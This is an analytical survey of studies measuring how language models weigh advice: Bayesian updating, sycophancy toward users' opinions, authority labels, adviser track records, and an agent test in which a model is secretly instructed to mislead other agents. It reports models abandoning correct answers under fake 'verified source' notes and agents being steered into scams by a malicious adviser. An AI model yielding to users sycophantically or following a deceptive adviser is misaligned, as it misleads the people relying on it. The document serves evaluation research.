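Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with this Bayesian standard. Their main results are for Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model from 2025. They asked it to choose between two answers for a city's latitude. They measured its confidence using the probabilities it gave to the two answer letters, after rescaling those probabilities to match how often it was right.

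A second prompt then introduced an adviser, described as another language model but invented by the experimenters, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or gave no visible answer. In half of the conversations the model could also see its own first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. Experimenters can't make human participants forget a first answer in this way. Combining these variations gave 36 conditions, with 2,000 questions in each.

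| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 points above ideal | 21.0 points above |
| Agrees | 5.1 points above | 9.0 points above |
| Opposes | 30.0 points below | 8.6 points above |

The table compares the model's final confidence in its first answer with the Bayesian ideal. When that answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as the ideal, and supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer even without advice, and cut the switching rate after opposing advice from 85.0% to 39.2%.

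In an ordinary conversation the first answer is visible, so both biases operate at once. In this experiment they nearly cancelled out, leaving the model slightly too sure of itself after an objection. After subtracting the average boost from seeing its own answer, Kumaran and colleagues calculate that the model still gave opposing advice 2.0 times the ideal weight when its first answer was visible. A tester who looked only at the final confidence would miss this and conclude that the model was a little stubborn.

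The direction of the 2.58 figure is more reliable than its size. The figure is the average of one ratio per question, calculated from probabilities, and these ratios become very large when the model starts out nearly certain. When the adviser's accuracy is 50%, the ideal change is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

The point at which the model changed its mind is easier to interpret. Kumaran and colleagues hid the model's first answer from it and measured the initial confidence at which it abandoned that answer half the time. For an ideal advisee, that confidence would equal the adviser's accuracy.

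| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which the model switched half the time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 96% |

On a two-answer question, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should have no effect. Some of the model's switches were chance variation, since it also changed answers when its first answer was hidden and it received no advice. But this variation can't explain why the switching point rose so far above the adviser's accuracy.

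Shared errors can't explain it either, though they may account for part of the gap between opposing and supporting advice. The prompt described the adviser as a model "trained on exactly the same dataset", which would be a reason to expect shared mistakes. A model that accounted for them should have yielded more readily to a stronger adviser but even less readily to a weaker one.

### Holding on to its own answer

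The researchers ran further experiments to find out why a visible first answer had so much influence. One possibility was that the model just copied whatever answer it saw. To test this, they gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned this planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was shown, so it was still checking the question.

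The effect disappeared in another experiment, where the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different language model. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when it could see the first answer and 31.3% when it couldn't. The model seems to have kept its first answer in the earlier experiment because it took the answer to be its own.

When the model could see its first answer, its confidence changed slightly too little after opposing advice, which looks like egocentric discounting in people. This is the fair condition to compare with people, because they always know their first answer. The model's confidence fell much too far only when its first answer was hidden, a condition with no human equivalent. People might overreact too if they could forget what they had first thought.

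GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also gave opposing advice too much weight and held on to visible answers. OpenAI's o1-preview held on to visible answers too, but OpenAI did not expose the probabilities needed to measure its confidence. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. The ratios of 2.58 and 1.095 describe one 12-billion-parameter model, so they are a poor guide to the models people use in late 2026.

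### A later test with stated accuracy

The closest later test is in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026). The model sees a suggested answer along with the question and never gives a first answer in that conversation, so the test isn't a replication. The researchers used two very small models from 2026, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. They described the source of the suggestion as right a certain percentage of the time, which they varied from 0% to 100%. They measured confidence by sampling about 200 replies and counting how many gave the suggested answer.

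The questions had four options, so a source with 25% accuracy did no better than chance, and a suggestion from a less accurate source should have made the suggested answer less likely. Both models moved toward the suggested answer even when the source's stated accuracy was 25% or 0%. When the stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the log-odds of the suggested answer should have risen by 5.89. They rose by 1.46 in Qwen (25% of the ideal response) and 0.40 in Gemma (7%).

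So these models gave useless advisers too much weight, as Gemma 3 had, and hardly distinguished them from excellent ones. As with numerical estimates, a single average weight could hide this. A tester should therefore report the slope of the observed changes against the ideal ones, along with the shift when the adviser is only guessing.

The same paper gives a reason to measure these changes in log-odds. In a larger set of tests that didn't state the source's accuracy, a suggestion added roughly the same amount on average to the log-odds of the suggested answer, whether that answer's initial probability was 10%, 90% or anything between. Bayesian updating on a source of fixed accuracy would also add a constant amount, although the models' updates were the wrong size.

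### Scoring without an answer key

Users often argue with models about questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether an action was wrong. A tester can't compute H or F for these questions, and nobody knows how accurate the adviser is. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by comparing a model's beliefs with one another.

Researchers ask the model for four probabilities in separate prompts. The first is the probability of an outcome, such as that people would judge an action acceptable. The next two are the probabilities of a piece of evidence if the outcome is true and if it is false. The last is the probability of the outcome given the evidence. Researchers use Bayes' rule to calculate what the last number should be from the first three.

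Suppose a model puts the chance that an action is acceptable at 60%. It thinks a certain detail has a 60% chance of being present if the action is acceptable and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the detail is present, these estimates imply that the action has a 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.08), or 82%, chance of being acceptable. Suppose the model instead gives 75% when told that the detail is present, 80% if the prompt adds that someone called Emma thinks the action is acceptable, and 90% if the prompt attributes that opinion to the user instead.

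The descriptive measure is the change in log-odds when the opinion is the user's instead of Emma's. Here that is ln(90/10) − ln(80/20) = 0.81. Emma's opinion serves as a control because an opinion can be evidence whoever holds it. The difference is the user's extra influence, which Atwell and colleagues treat as sycophancy.

The normative measure is the change in the model's distance from the implied 82%. Emma's opinion cuts this distance from 7 points to 2, and the user's opinion raises it to 8. For a set of questions, the researchers use the root mean square of the distances, which they call Bayesian error.

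They tested six models on moral judgments, on what different cultures find acceptable, and on how unfinished conversations would end.

| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion (log-odds) | Extra effect if the opinion is the user's | Bayesian error with no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 31 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 29 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 45 points |
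| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 26 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 20 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 27 points |

Every model gave the user extra influence. This extra influence would move the 3-billion-parameter Llama from 50% to 65%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 50% to 52%. The control makes the most difference for GPT-4o-mini. Comparing its answers with and without the user's opinion would have shown a shift of 0.40, all of which would have been counted as sycophancy, although four fifths of it also occurred when the opinion was a stranger's.

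The last column shows that the models' answers were already 20 to 45 points away from what their own numbers implied before anyone offered an opinion. The user's opinion made little difference by comparison. It raised Bayesian error by 4 to 6 points in the two Llama models and did not change it significantly in the other four.

### What the two measures assume

Atwell and colleagues also report that a user's opinion increased the error when a model's estimate was already above the implied probability, and mostly reduced it when the estimate was below. The first result is true by arithmetic, because it covers cases where the estimate was already too high and the opinion raised it further.

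A more serious weakness of the normative measure is that it keeps the implied probability the same after the user gives an opinion, even though the researchers write that a rational agent should treat that opinion as evidence. A model that gave a well-informed user's opinion the right weight would therefore appear to have become less rational. One remedy would be to ask the model how likely such a user would be to hold this opinion if the outcome were true and if it were false, and to include both answers in the calculation.

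The descriptive measure avoids that mistake but assumes that the user and the stranger are equally well informed. A user who asks about the etiquette of their own country probably knows more than a stranger named Emma, so some of the user's extra influence would be justified.

Both steps of the descriptive measure are worth reporting, because the user's extra influence can fall much more than the total effect of the user's opinion. When the researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on its most consistent answers, the extra influence fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the effect of a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the total effect of a user's opinion fell by only a third, from 1.16 to 0.78.

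### Evidence that arrives over several turns

A user who disagrees often raises several points in turn, and the model has to combine them. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It gave the models evidence without an adviser, so its results cover only one part of taking advice.

In the simplest task, the model sees 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn, and predicts the next flip after each one. If the coin has landed heads h times in t flips, the ideal probability of heads is (h + 1) / (t + 2), so after 75 heads in 100 flips it is 74.5%. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far and became nearly certain of the more frequent side.

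Another task shows that a model can draw the right conclusion from the evidence and then fail to use it. The model reads 50 film ratings from a new user, works out which of four types the user belongs to, and predicts the rating of another film. The table gives the distance between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones, where 0 means they are identical and 100 means they don't overlap.

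| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at recognising the user's type, but their rating predictions were further from the ideal. Some distance is inevitable, because the Bayesian calculation used full rating distributions and the models saw only averages, but that doesn't explain why the predictions got worse as recognition improved. A model taking advice might similarly conclude, correctly, that an adviser is unreliable and still follow the advice, so a tester should measure both the model's opinion of the adviser and its final answer.

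For two further tasks, which have no formula for the ideal answer, Samanta and colleagues present the same facts in different ways and check whether the model's judgment stays the same. In one task, the model either reads the facts of a Reddit post about a personal conflict or learns them in conversation with a simulated version of the poster. The models were less inclined to blame the poster in conversation, especially early on, though the larger ones mostly corrected this as more facts came out. Conversation more clearly hurt the models' judgment in the other task, which was medical. Even when the simulated patient described the symptoms accurately, five of the seven models assigned the correct level of urgency a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower than when they had read the same facts.

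*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that all the models, large and small, departed from ideal Bayesian updates even when prompted to follow Bayes' rule. The large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian ones.

Newer models can do much better when a problem gives them all the probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated the ideal probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over ten or more pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they closely approximated the answers to problems that have no exact solution.

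This is a problem for tests like the one with the latitudes, where the prompt gives the adviser's accuracy as a percentage and so turns the advice into a textbook exercise. A reasoning model may get a perfect score by doing the calculation, but still give in to a real user whose accuracy isn't stated.

### Measuring the model's confidence

All of these scores depend on how the tester measures confidence. The easiest way is to ask the model for a number, but that number may not reflect how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer a question, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or withdraw it. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

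Kumaran also compared the models' numerical confidence ratings with the probabilities that four models gave to the answer letters when they did not reason first. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher probability 62% to 80% of the time. It had the higher numerical rating 51% to 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A fall in stated confidence after advice may therefore show only that the model has become less willing to defend its answer.

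The confidence levels that models state also cluster at the ends of the scale. On one set of exam questions, Gemma 4 31B stated 100% confidence more than 98% of the time. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, and supporting advice can't raise confidence any further.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) found that the way of asking also matters for current models. The 15 setups included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model gave the probability of a statement before and after reading a sentence that supported or weakened it. All of them moved in the right direction on average. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. It also changed how far the models appeared to move, from 13.7 points less to 0.5 points more. A tester should therefore compare models only if they all answered in the same format.

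Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence without asking it for a number, and it works for models that reason before answering. But 20 identical answers are consistent with a confidence of either 98% or 99.9%, which are far apart on the log-odds scale.

### Coherent updates from a bad starting belief

Even with perfect measurements, a good Bayesian score doesn't mean the model reached a sensible conclusion. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to a set of answers of which only 70% are right. The adviser with 80% accuracy then disagrees. By Bayes' rule, confidence should fall from 95% to 82.6%. A model that makes exactly this change gets the ideal weight of 1 and keeps its answer, although its answers are right in only 36.8% of these disagreements.

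Another model with the same false confidence might drop to 36.8%. This model has given the advice a weight of 2.5 and would look gullible, but its final confidence is exactly right because its overreaction to the criticism made up for its overconfidence.

Kumaran and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling Gemma's confidence before calculating the ideal. When Gemma was shown neither advice nor its first answer, its final confidence was almost exactly right, so the rescaling also worked for a second answer. It may work less well once the model has read an objection.

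The weight measures how the model responded to the advice. When there is an answer key, the tester can also measure how good the model's final beliefs were by calculating the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. After the disagreements in this example, the coherent model scores 0.44 and the apparently gullible one 0.23.

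This second check isn't available on disputed questions. If a model starts 99% sure that a harmless custom is immoral and adjusts that belief by exactly the right amount for each new fact, its Bayesian error is zero.

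## Testing whether a model weighs the adviser's competence and motives

A tester who states the adviser's accuracy can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the advice should change a model's confidence. Users and other AI agents rarely come with a stated accuracy, so a model has to judge from other clues how much to trust them. This judgment matters most when the model can't check the advice. Suppose a model has no idea which of two answers is right. Advice from someone who is right 90% of the time should raise its confidence in the recommended answer to 90%, while advice from someone who is guessing should leave it at 50%. The model has only the source to go on, because both advisers may use the same words.

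In 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues used the term "epistemic vigilance" for people's ability to evaluate what others tell them. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) explains that it covers both the speaker (who is this?) and the message (is it coherent?). *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides vigilance about the speaker into vigilance about competence and vigilance about motives.

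Bad motives can cancel out any amount of competence. Suppose an adviser knows the right one of two answers with probability r, is honest with probability h, and otherwise recommends the answer it believes to be wrong. Its advice is then right with probability

h·r + (1 − h)·(1 − r)

If r and h are both 90%, the advice is right 82% of the time. If h is 50%, the advice is right half the time whatever r is, so it gives the model no information. If r is 90% but h is below 50%, the advice is wrong more often than right, and the model should lean toward the other answer.

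### Changing one cue at a time

To test how a model judges advisers, a tester keeps the question and the advice identical and changes only what the model learns about the adviser. The model also shouldn't be able to settle the question from the content. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports using equally plausible conflicting facts to prevent this.

| Cue | Two versions of the same advice | What a good advisee should do |
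|---|---|---|
| Track record | The adviser was right on 7 of 8 earlier questions, or on 4 of 8 | Accept much more readily after the better record |
| Claimed expertise | The adviser is "a domain expert" or just "someone", without proof | Respond little |
| Human or AI | A doctor or an algorithm, with the same record | Treat both alike |
| Incentive | The adviser earns nothing from a sale, or earns a commission | Discount the paid recommendation |

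The score is how much the model's acceptance of advice rises with the cue's real informativeness. For a track record, the tester can calculate the ideal rise using the rule for predicting a biased coin, (h + 1) / (t + 2), where h is now the number of correct answers out of t. This rule gives an adviser with 7 correct answers out of 8 an 80% chance of being right, and one with 4 out of 8 a 50% chance. The model's log-odds for the recommended answer should be ln(80/20) − ln(50/50) = 1.39 higher after the better record. If they are 0.7 higher, the model has responded about half as much as it should. For a cue that carries no information, the ideal rise is zero, so the tester reports the rise itself.

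The value of a label is harder to determine. If experts are right 90% of the time, other people are right 60% of the time, and half of those who call themselves experts are not, a self-described expert is right 75% of the time. If everyone claims to be an expert, the label carries no information. A tester can make the label's value clear by showing the model how labelled advisers did on earlier questions. Otherwise, a model that responds strongly to the label may be making a reasonable guess about how reliable such advisers are outside the test.

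Whether advice helps a model also depends on the model's own ability. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models and found that a source of the same reliability could help a model on questions it was bad at and harm it on questions it was good at. The tester should therefore compare the two versions of a cue on the same questions.

### Models that recognise the better source and don't use it

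Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, come closest to this design. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which two sources disagree about a fact, such as where something is. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. A model that goes by the records should change sides every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. They also asked the models, in separate conversations, which source had the better record. The table shows six of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

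| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

All six models could identify the better source, but only GPT-6 Sol always sided with it. Zhang and colleagues don't treat either answer as correct, since the better source could be wrong in a given case. Still, when two sources don't otherwise differ, a model has no reason to side with the one that has been right only half the time. GPT-5.4 did respond to other evidence, as its choices shifted by 70.2 points depending on whether the reports came from separate observations or a single one.

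A model can also use an adviser's record to decide when to check the adviser's work. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they could rely on an imperfect partner, check its work, help it or take over, each at a known cost. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

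Some of the weaker models overreacted to the evidence. When Chu and Huang changed only the partner's history, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its decision in all 36 pairs of histories, but it chose the best action for both histories in only 86.1% of the pairs. In one pair, the cheapest choice was an ordinary contract after the partner had succeeded and a performance-based contract after it had failed. Sonnet chose the performance-based contract after the success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after the failure. A test that checked only whether the model became more cautious after a failure would have missed this error.

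When models have to build up an adviser's track record themselves, they may stop too soon. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated 50 tasks in a row, each to one of two peers. They usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse of the two.

### Labels that nobody has verified

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested the effect of an adviser's label alone. They asked four models from 2024 and 2025 yes/no questions and told them that one, three, five or nine advisers had given a particular answer. The advisers were labelled as friends, experts or other language models, and their answer had a 50% chance of being right whatever the label. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when all nine advisers did.

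| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| Moral judgments | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

Some of the wrong answers would have occurred anyway, so the last column gives the range of the four models' ordinary error rates. On reading comprehension, nine wrong language models added about 5 points to the error rate, while nine wrong experts added about 25. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

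In this test the word "expert" carried no information, but the models couldn't have known that, since they saw each question separately and never learned the correct answer. Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the shift in log-odds for Llama 3.3 70B on the reading questions, and nine wrong experts moved it 8.0 toward their answer. Nine independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time would justify a shift of 9 × 1.39 = 12.5, so if the model believed the label, its response wasn't obviously too strong. A better criticism is that the model could have checked the experts' answer against the passage that came with each reading question.

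A label can be even more persuasive when it attributes the advice to a reference source. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions. The note began "According to the verified source" and gave a wrong answer. Seven of eight models abandoned between 45% and 88% of the answers they had got right without the note. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. In most of the models, the note had more effect than a user who claimed to be a domain expert and recommended the same wrong answer. In all five open-weight models, a hedged source had the least influence, and a source that was only labelled "verified" had the most.

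Other authority cues also have mixed effects. Job titles barely changed the gap between good and bad advice in the experiments by Qu and colleagues, while citations made five of the seven models tested by Basta and colleagues more likely to concede.

An adviser's professional status doesn't always influence a model more than their track record. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) described an adviser as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. They measured how far each description moved the log-odds toward the adviser's answer in three small open-weight models.

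| Model | Effect of a strong record instead of a poor one | Effect of being a professor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.91 | 0.79 |

A professor with a poor track record influenced the models less than an adviser with no description. The models were right to give past accuracy more weight than status, but the prompt merely stated both. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models can tell a demonstrated record from an unsupported claim of one.

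### Human experts and algorithms

Studies of whether models prefer human or machine advice seem to contradict one another. An early one, *Human aversion?* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), had GPT-4 combine two predictions into one. Before each round, the researchers showed GPT-4 how well both predictors had done in the previous round. They labelled the predictions as coming from humans or machine-learning models, or left them unlabelled. They then calculated how much weight GPT-4 gave each prediction from how close its final prediction was to each of the two.

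The human label lowered a predictor's weight by 1.5 points out of 100 when both predictors made large errors, and by 1.2 when both made small ones. The machine label made no significant difference. These effects are small, since the weights typically varied by 16 to 20 points for reasons the analysis didn't explain. Feng and colleagues' regression doesn't support their claim that GPT-4 punished human errors more severely than algorithmic ones. Each unit of error in the previous round lowered a human's weight by 0.063 points more than an unlabelled predictor's, and an algorithm's by 0.075 points more.

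GPT-4's stated trust did not reliably predict these weights. In the large-error condition, its trust ratings did not differ significantly between the labels, although the human label lowered the weight. In the small-error condition, both labels lowered its trust ratings, but only the human label lowered the weight.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, by Bo, Mok and Anderson, reports a larger mismatch in eight models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers first asked the models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, from flying a plane to recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100.

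They then showed the models ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. This time the models favoured the algorithm. When the predictions were about students' performance, for example, they bet on it 69.9% of the time, although it was the better predictor in only half of the trials.

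In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments with models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The table shows their regression estimates of how often a model would bet on the better predictor in a typical task.

| Better predictor | Smaller models, 2024 | Larger models, 2024 | Smaller models, 2026 | Larger models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 31% | 68% | 93% | 96% |
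| Algorithm | 78% | 97% | 98% | over 99% |

The bias toward algorithms and the stated preference for humans had both mostly disappeared. Only GPT-5 still showed a significant average gap in its ratings, and it favoured the algorithm. The contradiction seen in the 2024 tests therefore applies to those models, not to language models in general.

The models in Bajaj and Tiganj's tests favoured advisers who claimed expertise, not humans in general. In a second experiment, a human adviser and a language model adviser gave opposite answers. When a model changed its answer on the reading questions, it sided with the human in 91.2% of cases if the human was an expert, but in only 39.8% if the human was a friend. Bo and colleagues' models had an actual record to go by, and they compared the human with a specialised algorithm, not with another chatbot.

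### Paid and self-interested advice

Wu and colleagues ran three experiments on motives. In the first, two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both roles. The second player made an estimate, then either received advice from the first player or "spied" on that player's private answer. Both models moved their estimates further toward the spied answer than toward the advice. This makes sense, because a rival has a reason to give misleading advice but no reason to record a false answer for itself. The models also moved their estimates further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it.

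For the second experiment, the researchers used a formula for what a speaker wants:

speaker's goal = λ·(listener's gain) + (1 − λ)·(speaker's gain)

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). A vigilant listener uses the speaker's goal to estimate how good a recommended product is. A stranger earning a large commission would recommend even a poor product, so the listener learns little from the recommendation. A close friend with nothing to gain would recommend the product only if it were good.

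The researchers gave each model recommendations in finance, real estate and medicine from 16 speakers, one for each combination of four degrees of closeness and four sizes of incentive. The model rated the speakers' trustworthiness, their incentives and the product. The researchers then calculated what the product rating should be, given the other two. The correlation between the calculated and actual product ratings was 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was about 0.7 for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and only 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

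The third experiment used 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The same three leading models rated the channel's trustworthiness, its benefit from the deal and the quality of the product. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. When the prompt told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, the correlations rose to between 0.03 and 0.31. The fit was generally better for short messages than for long ones, which suggests the extra detail distracted the models from the motive.

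The large drop may partly reflect differences between the two experiments other than realism. In the second experiment, the model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, which made the differences in closeness and payment easy to notice. In the third, it rated each advert in a separate conversation, and every channel had a sponsor, so the incentives probably varied less. That would lower the correlation even if the model were equally vigilant.

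The score measures only whether a model's ratings are consistent with one another, so a model that trusted every channel completely could still score well. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the products were. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the advert test is worth repeating on current models.

### Helpful and malicious advisers

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to advice that the tester knows to be good or bad. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, worked as agents on 24 tasks. They had to find a safe download among websites with viruses, pick the best deal among listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the solution and gave advice at each step. It had secret instructions either to help or to mislead,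 and was presented to the agents only as an external adviser.

Without advice, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks. Benevolent advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points on average, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. The agents could gain at most about 29 points but could lose about 71, so the larger loss alone doesn't show that they were easier to mislead than to help. But losing more than half of their successes to a stranger's suggestions is a serious failure. The website tasks gave the most extreme results, but there were only four of them.

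The agents failed although they could often recognise bad advice. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the recommended action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), their ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for benevolent advice. As with the track records, the models did not make enough use of the information they had.

The researchers tried two remedies. One was a warning that the advice might be manipulative. The other, a "vigilance harness", had the model choose an action without seeing the advice and separately rate the action the adviser recommended. A formula then determined which of the two actions was used. The table gives approximate solve rates, calculated from the reported average changes.

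| Condition | Malicious advice | Benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, the agents did about as well as they would have done alone, whichever adviser they had. This is because the formula has an agent follow the adviser only if its trust in the adviser, λ, exceeds the agent's usual success rate. λ runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. After a first piece of advice with a positive rating v, it rises to 0.5 + v²/4. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time would therefore follow that advice only if v were above about 0.9, and one that succeeds more than 75% of the time would never follow it. The shopping and coding tasks require only one decision, so the adviser can't build more trust with later advice.

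### Impossible statistics

A model can also trust a source because it sounds rigorous. Pradhan and Goley showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest. It gave a number alone, a number with a plausible method and valid statistics, or a number with the same method and impossible statistics. In one case it claimed a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points, which is far too small for its sample of 2,400 customers.

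The researchers measured how far the model's estimate moved from the average of the other sources toward the dissenter's. This is the weight of advice, with that average replacing the model's first estimate as the starting point. In another condition, they gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
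|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Without the checklist, impossible statistics persuaded the models almost as much as valid ones. But when Pradhan and Goley showed them the claim about customers on its own and asked for a statistical review, every model found the specific error at least 95% of the time. Two other errors were harder to find, and the models rarely noticed one of them even in isolation, so part of the failure is lack of knowledge. In the chat, some models questioned the suspicious figure in their reasoning but relied on the source anyway.

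Every model that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less, and Pradhan and Goley conclude from this that prompting produces only "blanket skepticism". That is too pessimistic about the checklist, which widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models (from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4, for example). But a checklist that names the error in advance isn't a realistic defence, and a general instruction to think critically made little difference.

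### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from where the cue appears and what the model is asked to do with it. Batra and colleagues put the track record in the line that introduced the adviser, and Bo and colleagues asked directly which predictor to bet on. In both studies, even small or older models could make some use of a record. Zhang and colleagues placed the records in longer scenarios and asked about the disputed fact, and several newer models ignored the records. When Zhang's team restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B. It reached 64.4 points when they also organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing evidence. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to the records under any of these conditions.

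*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reports a similar gap in repeated negotiations. Agents formed accurate opinions of their counterparts but, without guidance on how to use those opinions, did not do significantly better than agents that kept none.

Even a single model can respond differently to different cues about an adviser. GPT-5.4 abandoned at least 45% of its right answers after a note from a "verified source", but swapping two sources' records changed its choices by only 6.3 points. A good advisee would respond more to the records than to the label. The comparison is only suggestive because the two tests used different questions. A proper test would give the same model both cues on the same questions, placing each cue once beside the advice and once earlier in a long document. It should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, which adviser is more reliable. This would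 show whether a model that follows the worse adviser fails to identify the better one, or identifies it but doesn't act on that information.

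## Checking whether a fix improves judgment or only firmness

A developer whose model gives in too easily can change its instructions, train it further or adjust its internal activity as it runs. Such fixes often make the model keep more of its right answers, which could mean better judgment or just more firmness. A simple test counts a fix as an improvement only if it raises either resistance or receptivity (another name for good-advice acceptance, H) without lowering the other.

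For example, if a fix raises resistance from 60% to 80% and lowers receptivity from 70% to 50%, d′ stays at about 0.8, so the model has only become less ready to switch.

The test is strict enough to fail a fix that raised resistance from 60% to 90% but lowered receptivity from 70% to 65%, even though d′ would double to about 1.7. After such a fix, the developer could make the model a little readier to switch, and both rates would end up higher than they were originally. So when the rates move in opposite directions, the tester should also check whether resistance rose more than it would have if the model had only become less ready to switch and lost the same amount of receptivity.

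### Six methods scored on both rates

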